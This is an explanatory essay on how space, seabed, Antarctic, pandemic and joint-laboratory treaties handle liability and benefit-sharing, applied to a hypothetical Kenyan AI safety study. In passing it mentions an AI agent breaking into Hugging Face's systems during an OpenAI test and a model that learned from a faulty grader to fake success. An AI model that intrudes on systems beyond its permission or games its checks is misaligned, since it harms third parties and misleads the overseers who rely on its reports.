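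On either reading, separate rules govern payment for damage. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a "launching state" is any state that launches an object, pays another to launch it, or provides the territory or facility. If the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay regardless of fault. If it damages another state's spacecraft in orbit, the launching state pays only if it or people for whom it is responsible were at fault. People on the ground took no part in the activity and could not protect themselves, whereas satellite operators have accepted some of the risk.

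Fault is hard to prove in orbit. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, collided with a working American one, Iridium 33, and destroyed it. Neither government brought a claim under the Liability Convention. The Russian satellite could not maneuver, and the American operator could have moved its own but did not know it needed to.

If states applied the ground rule to AI, Tanzania could make a strong claim on the shop's behalf. The United States provided the facility, and Kenya arguably arranged the "launch" through its university. Under the convention, states that launch an object together are each liable for all the damage, so Tanzania could collect the full $40,000 from either country and leave the two to divide the cost. But the convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, and loss of or damage to property, so a day of lost sales or a copied database might not count.

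### The Cosmos 954 claim

The only well-known claim under the convention arose from Cosmos 954, a Soviet naval surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor. It fell out of orbit on January 24, 1978, and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canadian and American teams searched a huge area in winter and recovered what they could.

The operation cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, leaving out costs it would have paid anyway, such as regular staff salaries. It argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use, and that international law entitled it to the cost of restoring the land. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim and a little over a fifth of the full cost, without accepting liability.

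Under strict liability, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been nearly impossible with a secret military satellite. Reaching a settlement still took more than three years. The convention allows a claims commission if talks fail, but the commission's decision is binding only if the parties have agreed to that. A victim without a determined government to press the claim could fare much worse.

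### The space station's cross-waiver

Partners in a joint project may prefer not to pay each other for damage. Under Article 16 of the 1998 agreement on the International Space Station, the partner states waive their claims against one another for damage in the course of station work, an arrangement called a cross-waiver. If a Japanese experiment damages an American laboratory module, the United States repairs its own module. Each partner must also get its contractors, users and customers to accept the same terms. Otherwise, an American contractor could still sue the Japanese agency.

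The waiver has several exceptions:

- A person who is injured, or the family of someone who dies, can still sue.
- It doesn't protect a party that causes damage through wilful misconduct.
- Disputes about intellectual property stay outside it, as do claims between a partner and its own contractors.
- If a partner fails to get its contractors to accept the waiver, it may have to pay for damage that results.

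A cross-waiver saves partners from arguing over blame and from insuring against one another's lawsuits. It works best if each partner can afford to repair its own equipment. The Kenyan university would benefit because, without a waiver, a mistake it made on the developer's servers could lead to a claim larger than its annual budget. The developer would give up a claim that it could probably never collect in full.

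The shop's owner never agreed to the study and could still sue both parties. The station agreement also preserves outsiders' claims, since the partners remain bound by the Liability Convention. Anthropic and Irregular could likewise have agreed not to sue each other over their misunderstanding, but that would not have affected the three organizations' claims.

### What a sponsoring state must do

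States that supervise private companies at sea have less liability for harm than launching states. A company may explore or mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it. In 2010 Nauru, a Pacific island state that wanted to sponsor a company, said it could not afford to pay for a serious accident. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining there, asked a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea what responsibilities sponsoring states have.

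The chamber answered in an advisory opinion on February 1, 2011, holding that a sponsoring state must use due diligence to make its company comply with the rules. The state must pass and enforce laws and supervise the company, because a contract with the company is not enough. The precautions must be stricter for riskier activities and may have to become stricter as knowledge improves. The chamber also held that the state has direct duties to take a precautionary approach, require the best environmental practices, ensure that the company assesses environmental effects, and give victims a way to claim compensation in its courts.

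Rich and poor states generally have the same duties. The judges worried that companies would otherwise set up in countries with weak rules, much as shipowners register ships under flags of convenience.

A sponsoring state has to pay only if it failed in these duties and its failure caused the damage. If it did everything required, the company alone is liable, and the damage may go uncompensated if the company is bankrupt. The chamber recognized this gap but declined to make the state pay the rest. It suggested that the Authority might create a trust fund for such cases.

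In the Kenyan case, the gap would appear if Kenya had required universities to check for internet connections before tests, inspected them regularly and still missed this connection. Kenya would then owe nothing, and if the university had no money or insurance and the developer had done nothing wrong, the shop's owner would get no compensation, even though every government involved had complied with its duties.

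### The Antarctic liability annex

In 2005, Antarctic governments adopted an annex on environmental emergencies that would cover accidents during research, tourism and supply trips. Operators would have to take reasonable precautions, prepare emergency plans and respond promptly to emergencies. An operator that failed to respond would be strictly liable for what others spent responding in its place. If nobody responded, it would still have to pay roughly what the response should have cost, in many cases into a common fund.

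The annex would require private operators to carry insurance or other financial security, and sets limits on liability. For an accident that does not involve a ship, the limit is 3 million special drawing rights (an international unit of account), or about $4 million. The limit does not apply if the operator caused the emergency on purpose, or acted recklessly and knew that an emergency would probably result.

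This liability is narrow. If spilled fuel kills a colony of penguins before anyone could respond, the operator owes nothing for their deaths. But the rule gives an operator a strong reason to start cleaning up at once, since waiting would not save money. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have owed Hugging Face the cost of rebuilding its machines, because Hugging Face did much of the work before OpenAI knew there was an emergency.

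More than twenty years later, the annex is still not in force because some of the countries that had a vote in 2005 have not approved it. Governments have found it easier to agree to guard against accidents in general than to accept having to pay for a particular one.

### Protection for good-faith researchers

Many AI researchers worry more about being sued by the developer than by a stranger. Looking for flaws in a model can violate its terms of use, and some tests might break laws against hacking. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but this policy does not stop private lawsuits.

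One argument for protecting researchers is that their work benefits others. If the Kenyan team finds a way to detect deception, users and developers everywhere benefit. But if the university has to pay for every accident, it may decide the study is not worth the risk. Even a lawsuit it would win could cost more than the study. Developers can afford lawyers, so the threat of lawsuits tends to silence outside researchers and leave the testing to the developers.

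One objection is that someone still bears the loss when the law excuses the researcher. The Tanzanian shop would pay $40,000 towards a study that it never heard of and that mainly helps an American company. If society benefits from the research, society should pay for it rather than a shopkeeper chosen at random.

A good purpose is also too easy to claim. OpenAI wanted to learn what its models could do and which safeguards they needed when it ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A law that protected everyone who does safety research in good faith could well protect OpenAI from liability to Hugging Face.

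These objections apply much less to protection from developers' lawsuits. When a researcher breaks a developer's terms of use, the developer is often just unhappy about the findings, and stopping it from suing harms no bystander. It makes sense to protect careful researchers from prosecution and from developers' lawsuits, while still letting third parties claim for damage. A law could also make protection depend on conduct that others can check, such as a written test plan, a check of the network connection, and notice within 72 hours to anyone affected.

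Somebody still has to pay the third parties, and insurance is the simplest way to arrange that. If the expected loss is $800 per study, a policy might cost $1,200, including the insurer's expenses and profit. The team could include this in its budget, so whoever funds the study would pay. But insurers have little experience with agents that break into other companies, and they may refuse to cover the largest losses. American law partly addresses this problem for rocket launches. It requires launch companies to insure themselves against claims from outsiders up to a set amount, and the government can ask Congress to pay part of any larger claims.

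A compensation fund could cover harm from AI research even if no insurer were willing to. The United States has used one for vaccine injuries since 1988. It pays injured people without requiring them to prove negligence, and it protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If 5,000 AI studies a year each had a 2 percent chance of causing a $40,000 loss, a similar fund would need $4 million a year, or $800 per study, plus running costs. A single $100 million accident would use up 25 years of contributions, so the fund would also need a reserve or a government guarantee.

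A flat fee would make careful teams pay for careless ones. The fund could reduce this unfairness by paying victims first and then recovering the money from anyone who was negligent. In the Kenyan case, the shop's owner would receive $40,000 without suing in a foreign court. The fund would then bill the university and its insurer, because the team had skipped a $300 check.

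## Sharing the benefits: seabed minerals and virus samples

A compensation fund would pay the Tanzanian shop for its lost day, but it would not give Kenya any of the $10 million the developer might save by using the team's method. Benefit-sharing is a duty to pass on part of the gains from a shared resource to people who did not extract or develop it. Governments have created such duties for metals on the ocean floor and for products made from virus samples, but for quite different reasons.

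### What there is to share

Safety research can yield at least six kinds of benefit, and some cost much more to share than others.

| Benefit | Example from the Kenyan study | What sharing costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | A report that a faulty grader taught the model to fake success | Little, unless competitors gain from it |
| Tools | Software for comparing checkpoints | Staff time to document and maintain it |
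| Training of researchers | A year in the developer's safety team for two Kenyan engineers | Salaries, staff time and perhaps some secrets |
| Access to safer models | Cheap use of the repaired model in Kenyan hospitals | Computing power for every query |
| Money | Part of the $10 million saving | The amount paid |
| A say in decisions | A seat on the committee that chooses which dangers to test for | Some control |

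Kenya would get some of this without any agreement, since its citizens can buy the repaired model like everyone else. Publishing the method would help Kenya less than it would help rival developers, which have the chips and engineers to use it the same week.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer other countries, separates benefit-sharing from power-sharing. Sharing a benefit leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, while sharing power alters it. For example, letting Kenya add Swahili questions to the tests an American model takes before release would share a benefit, while letting Kenya stop the release if the model fails them would share power. According to the essay, the line is fuzzy because a very large payment that the giver cannot take back also shifts power.

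### The seabed as common heritage

On November 1, 1967, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, Arvid Pardo, spoke for more than three hours about the ocean floor. Companies had begun to take an interest in nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal that lie on the seabed some five kilometres down. Pardo proposed a treaty making the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, and an international agency to control activity there. He acknowledged that Malta's request had caused "some astonishment, if not suspicion" (United Nations' *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967)). Pardo estimated that the seabed could provide poor countries with $5 billion a year as early as 1975.

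Governments wrote the idea into the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1982. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) gives the convention's main rules for the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. No state may claim any of it, and all states may use it for peaceful purposes. Mining must benefit humankind as a whole, with particular attention to developing countries, and states must share the proceeds fairly. Governments settled ownership of the seabed so that mining could begin, whereas in Antarctica they left ownership unsettled and banned mining.

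The convention created the International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, and planned a mining company called the Enterprise, which would belong to the Authority and mine on humanity's behalf. To provide the Enterprise with sites, the convention required any company that wanted to mine to survey an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value and give the Authority its data. The Authority would then choose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or a developing country and leave the company the other. A company that offered halves worth $6 billion and $4 billion could expect to end up with the $4 billion half, so it had a reason to divide the area evenly.

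Private miners also had to supply the Enterprise with their technology, on fair commercial terms, if it could not buy what it needed on the open market. Governments had to help finance its first mine. A ceiling on seabed production protected countries that mined the same metals on land.

Mining companies would thus have had to survey sites for a competitor financed by their own governments and sell it their equipment. In 1982 President Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the convention, and Britain and West Germany stayed out too. Some Americans feared that compulsory transfer would give adversaries militarily useful technology, such as equipment for hunting submarines. UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer* replies that Article 302 never required a country to disclose information against its essential security interests. This answers part of the security objection but does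 not address the commercial objection to helping a competitor.

By November 1993 the convention had the 60 ratifications it needed to take effect, but hardly any came from industrial countries, so its system for sharing mining profits had very few members that could mine.

### What governments gave up in 1994

Governments then rewrote the rules in the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the convention wherever the two conflict.

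| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to supply it if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the market; the Authority may ask miners to help |
| The Enterprise | Governments had to help finance its first mine | Governments owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling protected mines on land | No ceiling; mining follows "sound commercial principles" |
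| Reserved sites | For the Enterprise or developing countries | Kept, but the company that surveyed a site gets first refusal on a joint venture with the Enterprise there |

The agreement also gave industrial countries more control over the Authority's 36-member Council. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the metals and four to the biggest investors in seabed mining. Each group votes as a chamber, and a majority in any chamber can block an important decision, so three countries may be enough. Refusing a mine is harder still, because once the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it.

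The changes persuaded most industrial countries to join, though not the United States. The other countries kept the principle of common ownership, the reserved sites and a say in decisions. Kenya, for example, will take a Council seat for three years in January 2027. It did not have to mount an expedition to get the seat, as it would to earn a vote on Antarctica. But a poor country that wants a mining machine has to buy one, and if it cannot, the agreement only obliges others to cooperate.

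### Three decades without a mine

The Authority has never approved commercial mining. According to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026), the Enterprise is still in development and talks on a mining code will continue into 2027. Companies and governments have only explored the seabed. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) counts 31 exploration contracts. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause until scientists knew more about the damage mining might do.

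JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that the Council's March meeting left questions open, including how to divide the proceeds. In July some delegates worried that there might be little to divide. If mining brought in $200 million a year and half went to compensate countries whose mines on land had lost business, the other $100 million would come to just over one cent per person on Earth. That money would do more good as a research or training fund.

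The reserved sites have also worked differently from the original plan. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, explores such sites through two subsidiaries, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. The two countries receive payments, but the parent company's shareholders would get much of any profit. Delegates are still debating what it means for a sponsoring state to have "effective control" of a mining company.

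The same firm is now seeking permission outside the Authority. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters, under an American law from 1980. The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary. The US government told the July meeting that it had approved no applications. By the end of September it had certified the company's exploration application, an intermediate step, and conservation groups had sued (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). The company expects a decision on its exploration licence and commercial permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

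The leases that the US government sold in November cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, as Tomassoni (2026) notes in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, so the Authority has no claim on them.

In January 2026 the Authority asked all 21 of its contractors about possible breaches of their obligations. The Metals Company's two subsidiaries responded by filing the first lawsuits against the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for such cases. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that the Chamber's orders of July 18 leave the main dispute undecided. The orders require the Authority to give the subsidiaries information about its procedure, and require both sides to avoid making the dispute worse.

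Greenpeace told the July meeting that data the subsidiaries collected under the Authority's contracts had helped shape the American application. If so, the company used rights granted by the Authority, which manages the seabed on humanity's behalf, to plan a mine whose profits might never be shared. The Authority can end a contract, but it has no ships to stop a miner with an American permit. Nearly all governments at the meeting said that mining without the Authority's consent would be unlawful. The United States is not a party to the convention and does not accept that the Authority's rules bind it.

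### Samples and data from the high seas

Governments tried a different order of payment for marine life. The United Nations' *Agreement under UN Convention on Law of the Sea* (2023), usually called the High Seas Treaty, has been in force since January 17, 2026. Among other things, it covers genetic material from organisms in international waters, which companies may use to develop medicines or industrial enzymes. Its rules on sharing work roughly like this:

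1. Researchers announce a collecting trip on a public platform, six months ahead if possible.
2. Within a year of collecting, they report what they found and where they will keep the samples and data. An identifier links later work to the original batch.
3. Anyone who uses the material deposits samples and genetic data in public collections and databases, normally within three years of starting.
4. Developed countries pay into a fund every year, whether or not anyone has sold a product.

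The yearly payment is half of what a country contributes to the treaty's budget, so a government that owed $1 million to the budget would pay another $500,000 into the fund. The parties can later replace this with other payments, such as a percentage of sales.

The treaty lists common heritage among its principles, next to the freedom of scientific research. It provides for sharing knowledge first and leaves the division of profits for later. This suits genetic material better than nodules, because two laboratories can study the same sequence but cannot both smelt the same nodule. It is not yet known whether researchers will report as they should, because the parties do not hold their first conference until early 2027.

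### Indonesia's refusal and the influenza framework

For decades countries sent influenza samples to laboratories in a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) without asking for anything in return, and companies used the samples to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia, which had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples. It had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus, and it doubted that Indonesians could get or afford it.

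The refusal was dangerous, because scientists need fresh samples to notice when a virus starts to spread more easily between people, and Indonesians would have been among the first to suffer from a missed warning. But the complaint was fair. When a different influenza virus caused a pandemic in 2009, rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine.

In 2011 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires companies to give something in return for virus samples that had previously been shared for free. A vaccine company that wants samples from the network signs a contract and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can donate a share of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, typically 10 percent, or reserve a similar share at affordable prices. It can also license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries.

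Companies that use the network also pay a total of about $28 million a year, which was half of the network's estimated running costs when the framework began. WHO spends most of this on preparation, such as improving laboratories in poorer countries, so there are some benefits even without a pandemic. The vaccine promises remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The framework's contracts cover only physical samples, so a company that can build a vaccine from a published genetic sequence may never need to sign one.

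### The 20 percent rule applied to 100 million doses

The WHO Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, would extend this exchange to other diseases. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would offer WHO a target of 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the offered share at affordable prices.

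Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 million doses at a cost of $4 each. Rich countries pay $20 a dose and WHO pays $6.

| Destination | Doses | Price per dose | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, donated | 10 million | $0 | $0 |
| WHO, reserved | 10 million | $6 | $60 million |
| Other buyers | 80 million | $20 | $1,600 million |

The company earns $1.66 billion instead of $2 billion. Production costs $400 million in either case, so its profit falls by about a fifth, from $1.6 billion to $1.26 billion. The charge is substantial, but the company remains very profitable.

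Timing matters nearly as much as the number of doses. If the factory produces 10 million doses a month, WHO should get 2 million every month, starting with the first. A promise of 20 million doses without a schedule would let the company serve its richest customers first and send WHO its share at the end, after many of the people it was meant for had already caught the disease.

WHO might also receive fewer than 20 million doses, because the text allows some flexibility over the reserved part and WHO would have to find $60 million to buy it. Only the 10 million donated doses are a firm minimum, enough for 5 million people if each needs two.

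WHO would distribute the doses by risk and need, so supplying the first sample would not give Kenya a stronger claim than Peru. Countries would collectively supply samples and receive vaccines. This is less harsh than trading samples directly for vaccines, but it gives each country less reason to send its own samples promptly.

### The missing annex

The 20 percent rule does not yet bind anyone. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they finish an annex on access to pathogens, and in May 2026 they gave themselves another year to do so. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two models that negotiators compared in July. African countries want supplying countries to keep control of their samples and the raw data, and users to accept binding duties from the start. The European Union would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different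 conditions for different users.

Both models include legally binding contracts and would give each sample an identifier that stays with any genetic sequence read from it. The dispute is over how complete the contracts should be. More than 80 countries submitted full standard contracts in December 2025. The EU and other industrialized countries replied that imposing all duties at the earliest stage of research would burden small companies and drive scientists to sources outside the system.

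The September round ended without consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that delegates were still discussing whether to leave out influenza viruses, which have their own framework. On November 13, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) again gave May 2027 as the goal.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, an advocacy group, doubts that withholding samples gives countries much leverage. If an outbreak reaches 30 countries and 29 insist on a contract, a company can get its sample from the other one. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026), Love proposes instead that the duty to share benefits apply when a government authorizes or buys the vaccine. This would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove which sample a company had used. But it would depend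 on governments with large markets, and in a pandemic those governments want the doses for their own citizens.

### "It belongs to all" and "you gave, so you receive"

Under common heritage, a country has a claim because it is part of humanity. Landlocked Chad has the same right to seabed revenue as a state with a research fleet, without having to show that it contributed anything. In an exchange, the claim comes from having supplied something that others wanted, either directly or as part of a group. The parties have to agree on the terms for handing over a virus, but not on who owns it.

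Common heritage fails if a strong country takes the resource without joining, as the United States may do with nodules. An exchange fails if the user can find another supplier. It also attaches conditions to something that people may have a duty to give freely, such as an early warning of disease.

Governments usually mix the two ideas. Pandemic doses would go to the people in greatest need, even though the duty to provide them comes from a trade. Seabed minerals belong to everyone, but the rules give the company that surveyed a site a better chance of mining it.

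### What AI researchers give and receive

Common ownership is harder to argue for an AI model than for a seabed nodule. The nodule was there before anyone looked for it, while the model exists because a company paid to train it. Humanity has a better claim to what went into the model, including text written by people all over the world and decades of publicly funded research. That might justify sharing some of the profits, but it does not show that everyone owns the weights. The case for sharing findings about serious dangers need not depend on common ownership, because whoever discovers a danger is no less safe after warning others.

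An exchange looks more promising at first, because outside researchers give developers test methods, reports of faults and sometimes an explanation of the cause. In return they may get access, computing credits, a publication or a bounty, though no general rule entitles them to any of these. In 2025, OpenAI offered a $25,000 bounty to the first person to find a universal jailbreak for its biology safeguards.

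The bargaining positions are also reversed: in 2007 Indonesia held the virus that the companies needed, whereas in the Kenyan case the developer holds the checkpoints that the team needs for its study. If the two negotiate alone, the team will probably accept whatever it is offered. A standard contract that every developer used, like those for influenza samples, would protect the team better.

The contract could promise the university 10 percent of any saving. If the developer saved $10 million, the university would receive $1 million, enough to pay eight researchers $30,000 a year for about four years. But savings are harder to verify than the number of vaccine doses, because only the developer can estimate them, and it could argue that its own engineers would have found the faulty grader a week later.

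A percentage would also give the team the wrong incentive, because the team would earn more by finding faults that waste computing power than faults that endanger the public. The open letter on embedded evaluators asked that their pay not depend on what they find, and a royalty would go against that request. The developer could avoid this problem by promising fixed benefits whatever the result, such as another six weeks of access, two training places and the right to publish.

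Researchers also should not withhold reports of dangerous faults to get a better deal. A tester who knew that a model would help people make a pathogen, but kept quiet until the developer paid, would be putting strangers at risk, as Indonesia did by withholding virus samples. The yearly payments for influenza suggest a better arrangement. If a network of outside testers cost $100 million a year, the developers that used its reports could together pay half, and the testers would not need to withhold reports to get paid.

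### Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI

Most benefit-sharing proposals concern the gains from AI in general, and safety research is a small part of those gains. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) defines AI benefit-sharing as efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic or broader social benefits, and criticizes both "sharing" and "benefits" as still vague. It mentions several mechanisms, including the Windfall Clause, under which a developer promises in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit.

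*Sharing the AI Windfall* treats benefits mainly as a bargaining tool. The United States could offer money, supervised use of advanced models, help with defence or a seat in discussions about how to test and release AI. In return, other countries would adopt safety rules, keep dangerous systems from spreading or give up some of their own development. A country would receive benefits for what it agreed not to do, which fits neither of the two older justifications. The essay argues that benefits alone would probably not persuade China to stop developing its most advanced systems, and that the United States might have to share power to achieve this.

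Wiaterek and Snoeij worry that such deals would strengthen the United States and China and leave everyone else dependent on them. They look for countries that can make their own demands, and suggest India because it is a huge open market and OpenAI's second largest. India could ask for help building advanced AI at home as well as access to foreign models. Love's argument about vaccines supports this, since a buyer with a large market has leverage even if it supplied nothing. Kenya has much less leverage unless it negotiates jointly with other African countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij offer this as a direction for research and do not work out a scheme.

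**Security.** Governments treat AI as a matter of national security, and a shared model might help the recipient build weapons or catch up with the country that shared it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to reduce these risks. The United States could share a model that is one to three generations old, or one made only for a purpose such as healthcare. It could also filter the model's answers, monitor its use, limit its speed and keep the ability to cut off access. Each precaution makes sharing safer but also makes the model less useful to a country that wants independence. Much safety work, such as a Swahili test suite or a procedure for reporting incidents, needs fewer precautions.

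**Incentives.** Companies may invest less if they have to give away what they earn, and the 1982 seabed rules show that they and their governments may refuse to take part. A windfall clause reduces this problem by exempting ordinary profits. If a developer owed 10 percent of annual profits above $100 billion, it would pay nothing in most years and $2 billion in a year when it made $120 billion. But poor countries might wait as long for the money as they have for Pardo's $5 billion. Wiaterek and Snoeij point out that ordinary markets will not make up for the delay, because developers see little profit and considerable regulatory risk in many poorer countries.

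A country that gives up its own AI programme in exchange for benefits has to trust that the benefits will continue. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests treaties, small reversible steps and valuable assets held by a third party, but says these might fail if AI made one country so strong that it could break its promises with few consequences. Less dramatic policy changes can also end access, as Washington's directive to Anthropic did in June 2026. A Kenyan engineer trained by the company would have kept her skills even after access ended.

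## Joint laboratories: CERN, ITER and the space station

States that build one very expensive machine together have to agree on how to divide time on the machine, jobs, building contracts and the ownership of results. An hour used by one team is unavailable to the others, whereas Antarctica has room for dozens of research stations and fifty laboratories can study copies of the same virus. CERN, the fusion project ITER and the International Space Station each have a different arrangement.

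### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has 25 member states. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members pay in proportion to national income, though they can agree to cap large contributions or reduce those of poor countries.

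CERN's members owe 1,232 million Swiss francs for 2026. CERN lists Germany's share as 20.4 percent, Britain's as 15.1 percent and Estonia's as 0.17 percent, or about 2 million francs. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote on the governing Council. The 13 members that pay least together contribute an eighth of the total, and they could outvote the other 12 on any question that needs only a simple majority.

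The large contributors have some protection. The budget needs two thirds of the votes, and some proposals first go to a Finance Committee, where votes also take into account how much each state pays. The committee's recommendation on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026) needed a majority of states that together paid at least 51 percent of contributions. Germany, Britain and France together pay 48.5 percent, so they could block a recommendation with one more member, even one that pays as little as Slovakia (0.53 percent).

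Associate members pay less than they would as full members, but have no vote. Eleven full members pay less than India, an associate member that contributes 18.9 million francs.

Committees of physicists allocate time on CERN's accelerators by judging the scientific merit and feasibility of the experiments that teams propose. Countries do not get more time by paying more, and international guidelines from 1980 say that a team's nationality should not affect the choice. A small country with a few excellent physicists can therefore use a machine it could never afford alone, but a country without such physicists pays its share mainly for results that it could have read for free.

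CERN tracks contracts by country. Its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* rates 18 of the 25 members as "poorly balanced" for supply contracts from March 2026, meaning their companies win too little compared with what their governments pay. Germany and Britain are among them, while France and Switzerland, which host the laboratory, are well balanced. Estonia is also well balanced, but it pays so little that a few modest contracts are enough. If a company from a poorly balanced country bids up to 20 percent more than the lowest bidder, CERN may let it match the lower price.

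### ITER

Seven partners are building ITER in southern France to show that nuclear fusion can work as a large-scale source of energy. ITER lists the European Union's share of the construction cost as 45.6 percent, and the shares of China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States as 9.1 percent each. These figures are rounded from five elevenths and one eleventh. As the host, France pays a fifth of Europe's share, which is as much as China pays. Once the reactor is running, Europe's share will fall to 34 percent, the United States and Japan will pay 13 percent each, and the other four partners will pay 10 percent each.

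ITER's partners deliver about nine tenths of their contributions as finished parts and buildings instead of money. This keeps jobs at home and teaches each partner's companies how to build pieces of a fusion reactor. The European Commission says more than €6 billion has gone to European industry this way.

It also means that one late or faulty part can hold up the whole project. If each of the seven partners independently has an 80 percent chance of delivering on time, the chance that all seven will is only 21 percent. Parts made in factories on different continents also have to fit together.

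In 2006 the partners expected to start the machine in 2016. By 2022 the target was December 2025, which Science|Business already described as unlikely because of supply problems during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Engineers then found defects in the reactor vessel and in cooling pipes. In 2024 ITER's director-general presented a schedule in which research starts in 2034 and experiments with the fuel a power plant would use start in 2039. In-kind payment is only one cause of these delays. Another is that nobody has built such a reactor before.

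All seven ITER partners get the experimental results and share the intellectual property. If one partner patents an invention it made for the project, the others can use it for free in publicly funded fusion research, though companies may have to pay for a commercial licence. India therefore gets the same knowledge as Europe while paying a fifth as much towards construction.

That is a good deal for India, but ITER offers no cheaper membership. The EU budget sets aside €5.6 billion for ITER from 2021 to 2027, which covers Europe's share except for the fifth that France pays. At that rate, a one-eleventh share would cost about €200 million a year, roughly 90 times what Estonia pays CERN. Estonia takes part in ITER only through the European Union.

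### The space station

The space station's partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries. Besides the agreement of 1998 with its cross-waiver, their space agencies have separate agreements on who may use what. Russia keeps the use of its own modules. The others divide the electricity and crew time for research on the rest of the station:

| Partner | Share of electricity and crew time |
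|---|---|
| United States | 76.6% |
| Japan | 12.8% |
| Europe | 8.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% |

They divide the common running costs in the same proportions, but not the space for experiments. Europe and Japan each keep 51 percent of the space in the laboratory they supplied. The United States gets 46.7 percent of each laboratory's space, and Canada gets 2.3 percent.

Canada earned its share of research time on the space station mainly by building the station's robotic arm. If the crew had 70 hours a week for research, Canada would get about an hour and a half. It can use that time for its own priorities without having to persuade a committee that its experiment is better than an American one.

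The space station partners mostly trade goods and services instead of paying each other. Europe built two connecting modules for the United States in return for the launch of its Columbus laboratory, and later covered its share of the station's running costs by flying cargo there. A small partner can do well from barter if it makes something the others need, but the terms depend on bargaining because items such as the station's robotic arm have no market price.

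An invention made on the space station falls under the patent law of the country that registered the module where it was made. For example, something a Canadian invents in the Japanese laboratory counts as invented in Japan for patent purposes.

### The Kenyan study under each set of rules

Suppose governments set up a joint AI safety laboratory with a budget of $600 million a year and 10 million hours of chip time. Under the United Nations' scale of assessments, Kenya would contribute 0.04 percent of the budget. If chip time were divided in the same proportion, Kenya would get 4,000 hours, but the Kenyan team needs 50,000 to compare its checkpoints.

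| Rules | Kenya's yearly payment | Chip time for the team | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | $240,000 | 50,000 hours if the reviewers choose the study, otherwise none | Published |
| ITER | About $55 million, or part of a group's payment | Whatever the partners agree | Shared among the partners |
| Space station | $240,000 | 4,000 hours a year, guaranteed | Depends on who supplied the equipment |

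Under the space station's rules, the team would have to save up its hours for more than twelve years, unless Kenya got extra time in exchange for something such as testing the other members' models in Swahili. The team would have a much better chance under CERN's rules, but the reviewers might prefer teams they already know. The laboratory could reduce that problem by reserving 5 percent of its time for teams from small contributors and choosing among them on merit. ITER's rules would work for Kenya only if it joined with other African countries, the way Estonia takes part through the European Union.

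### After Russia invaded Ukraine

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there under a five-year cooperation agreement. The CERN Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In December 2023, the Council decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Belarus ended on June 27, 2024, and with Russia on November 30.

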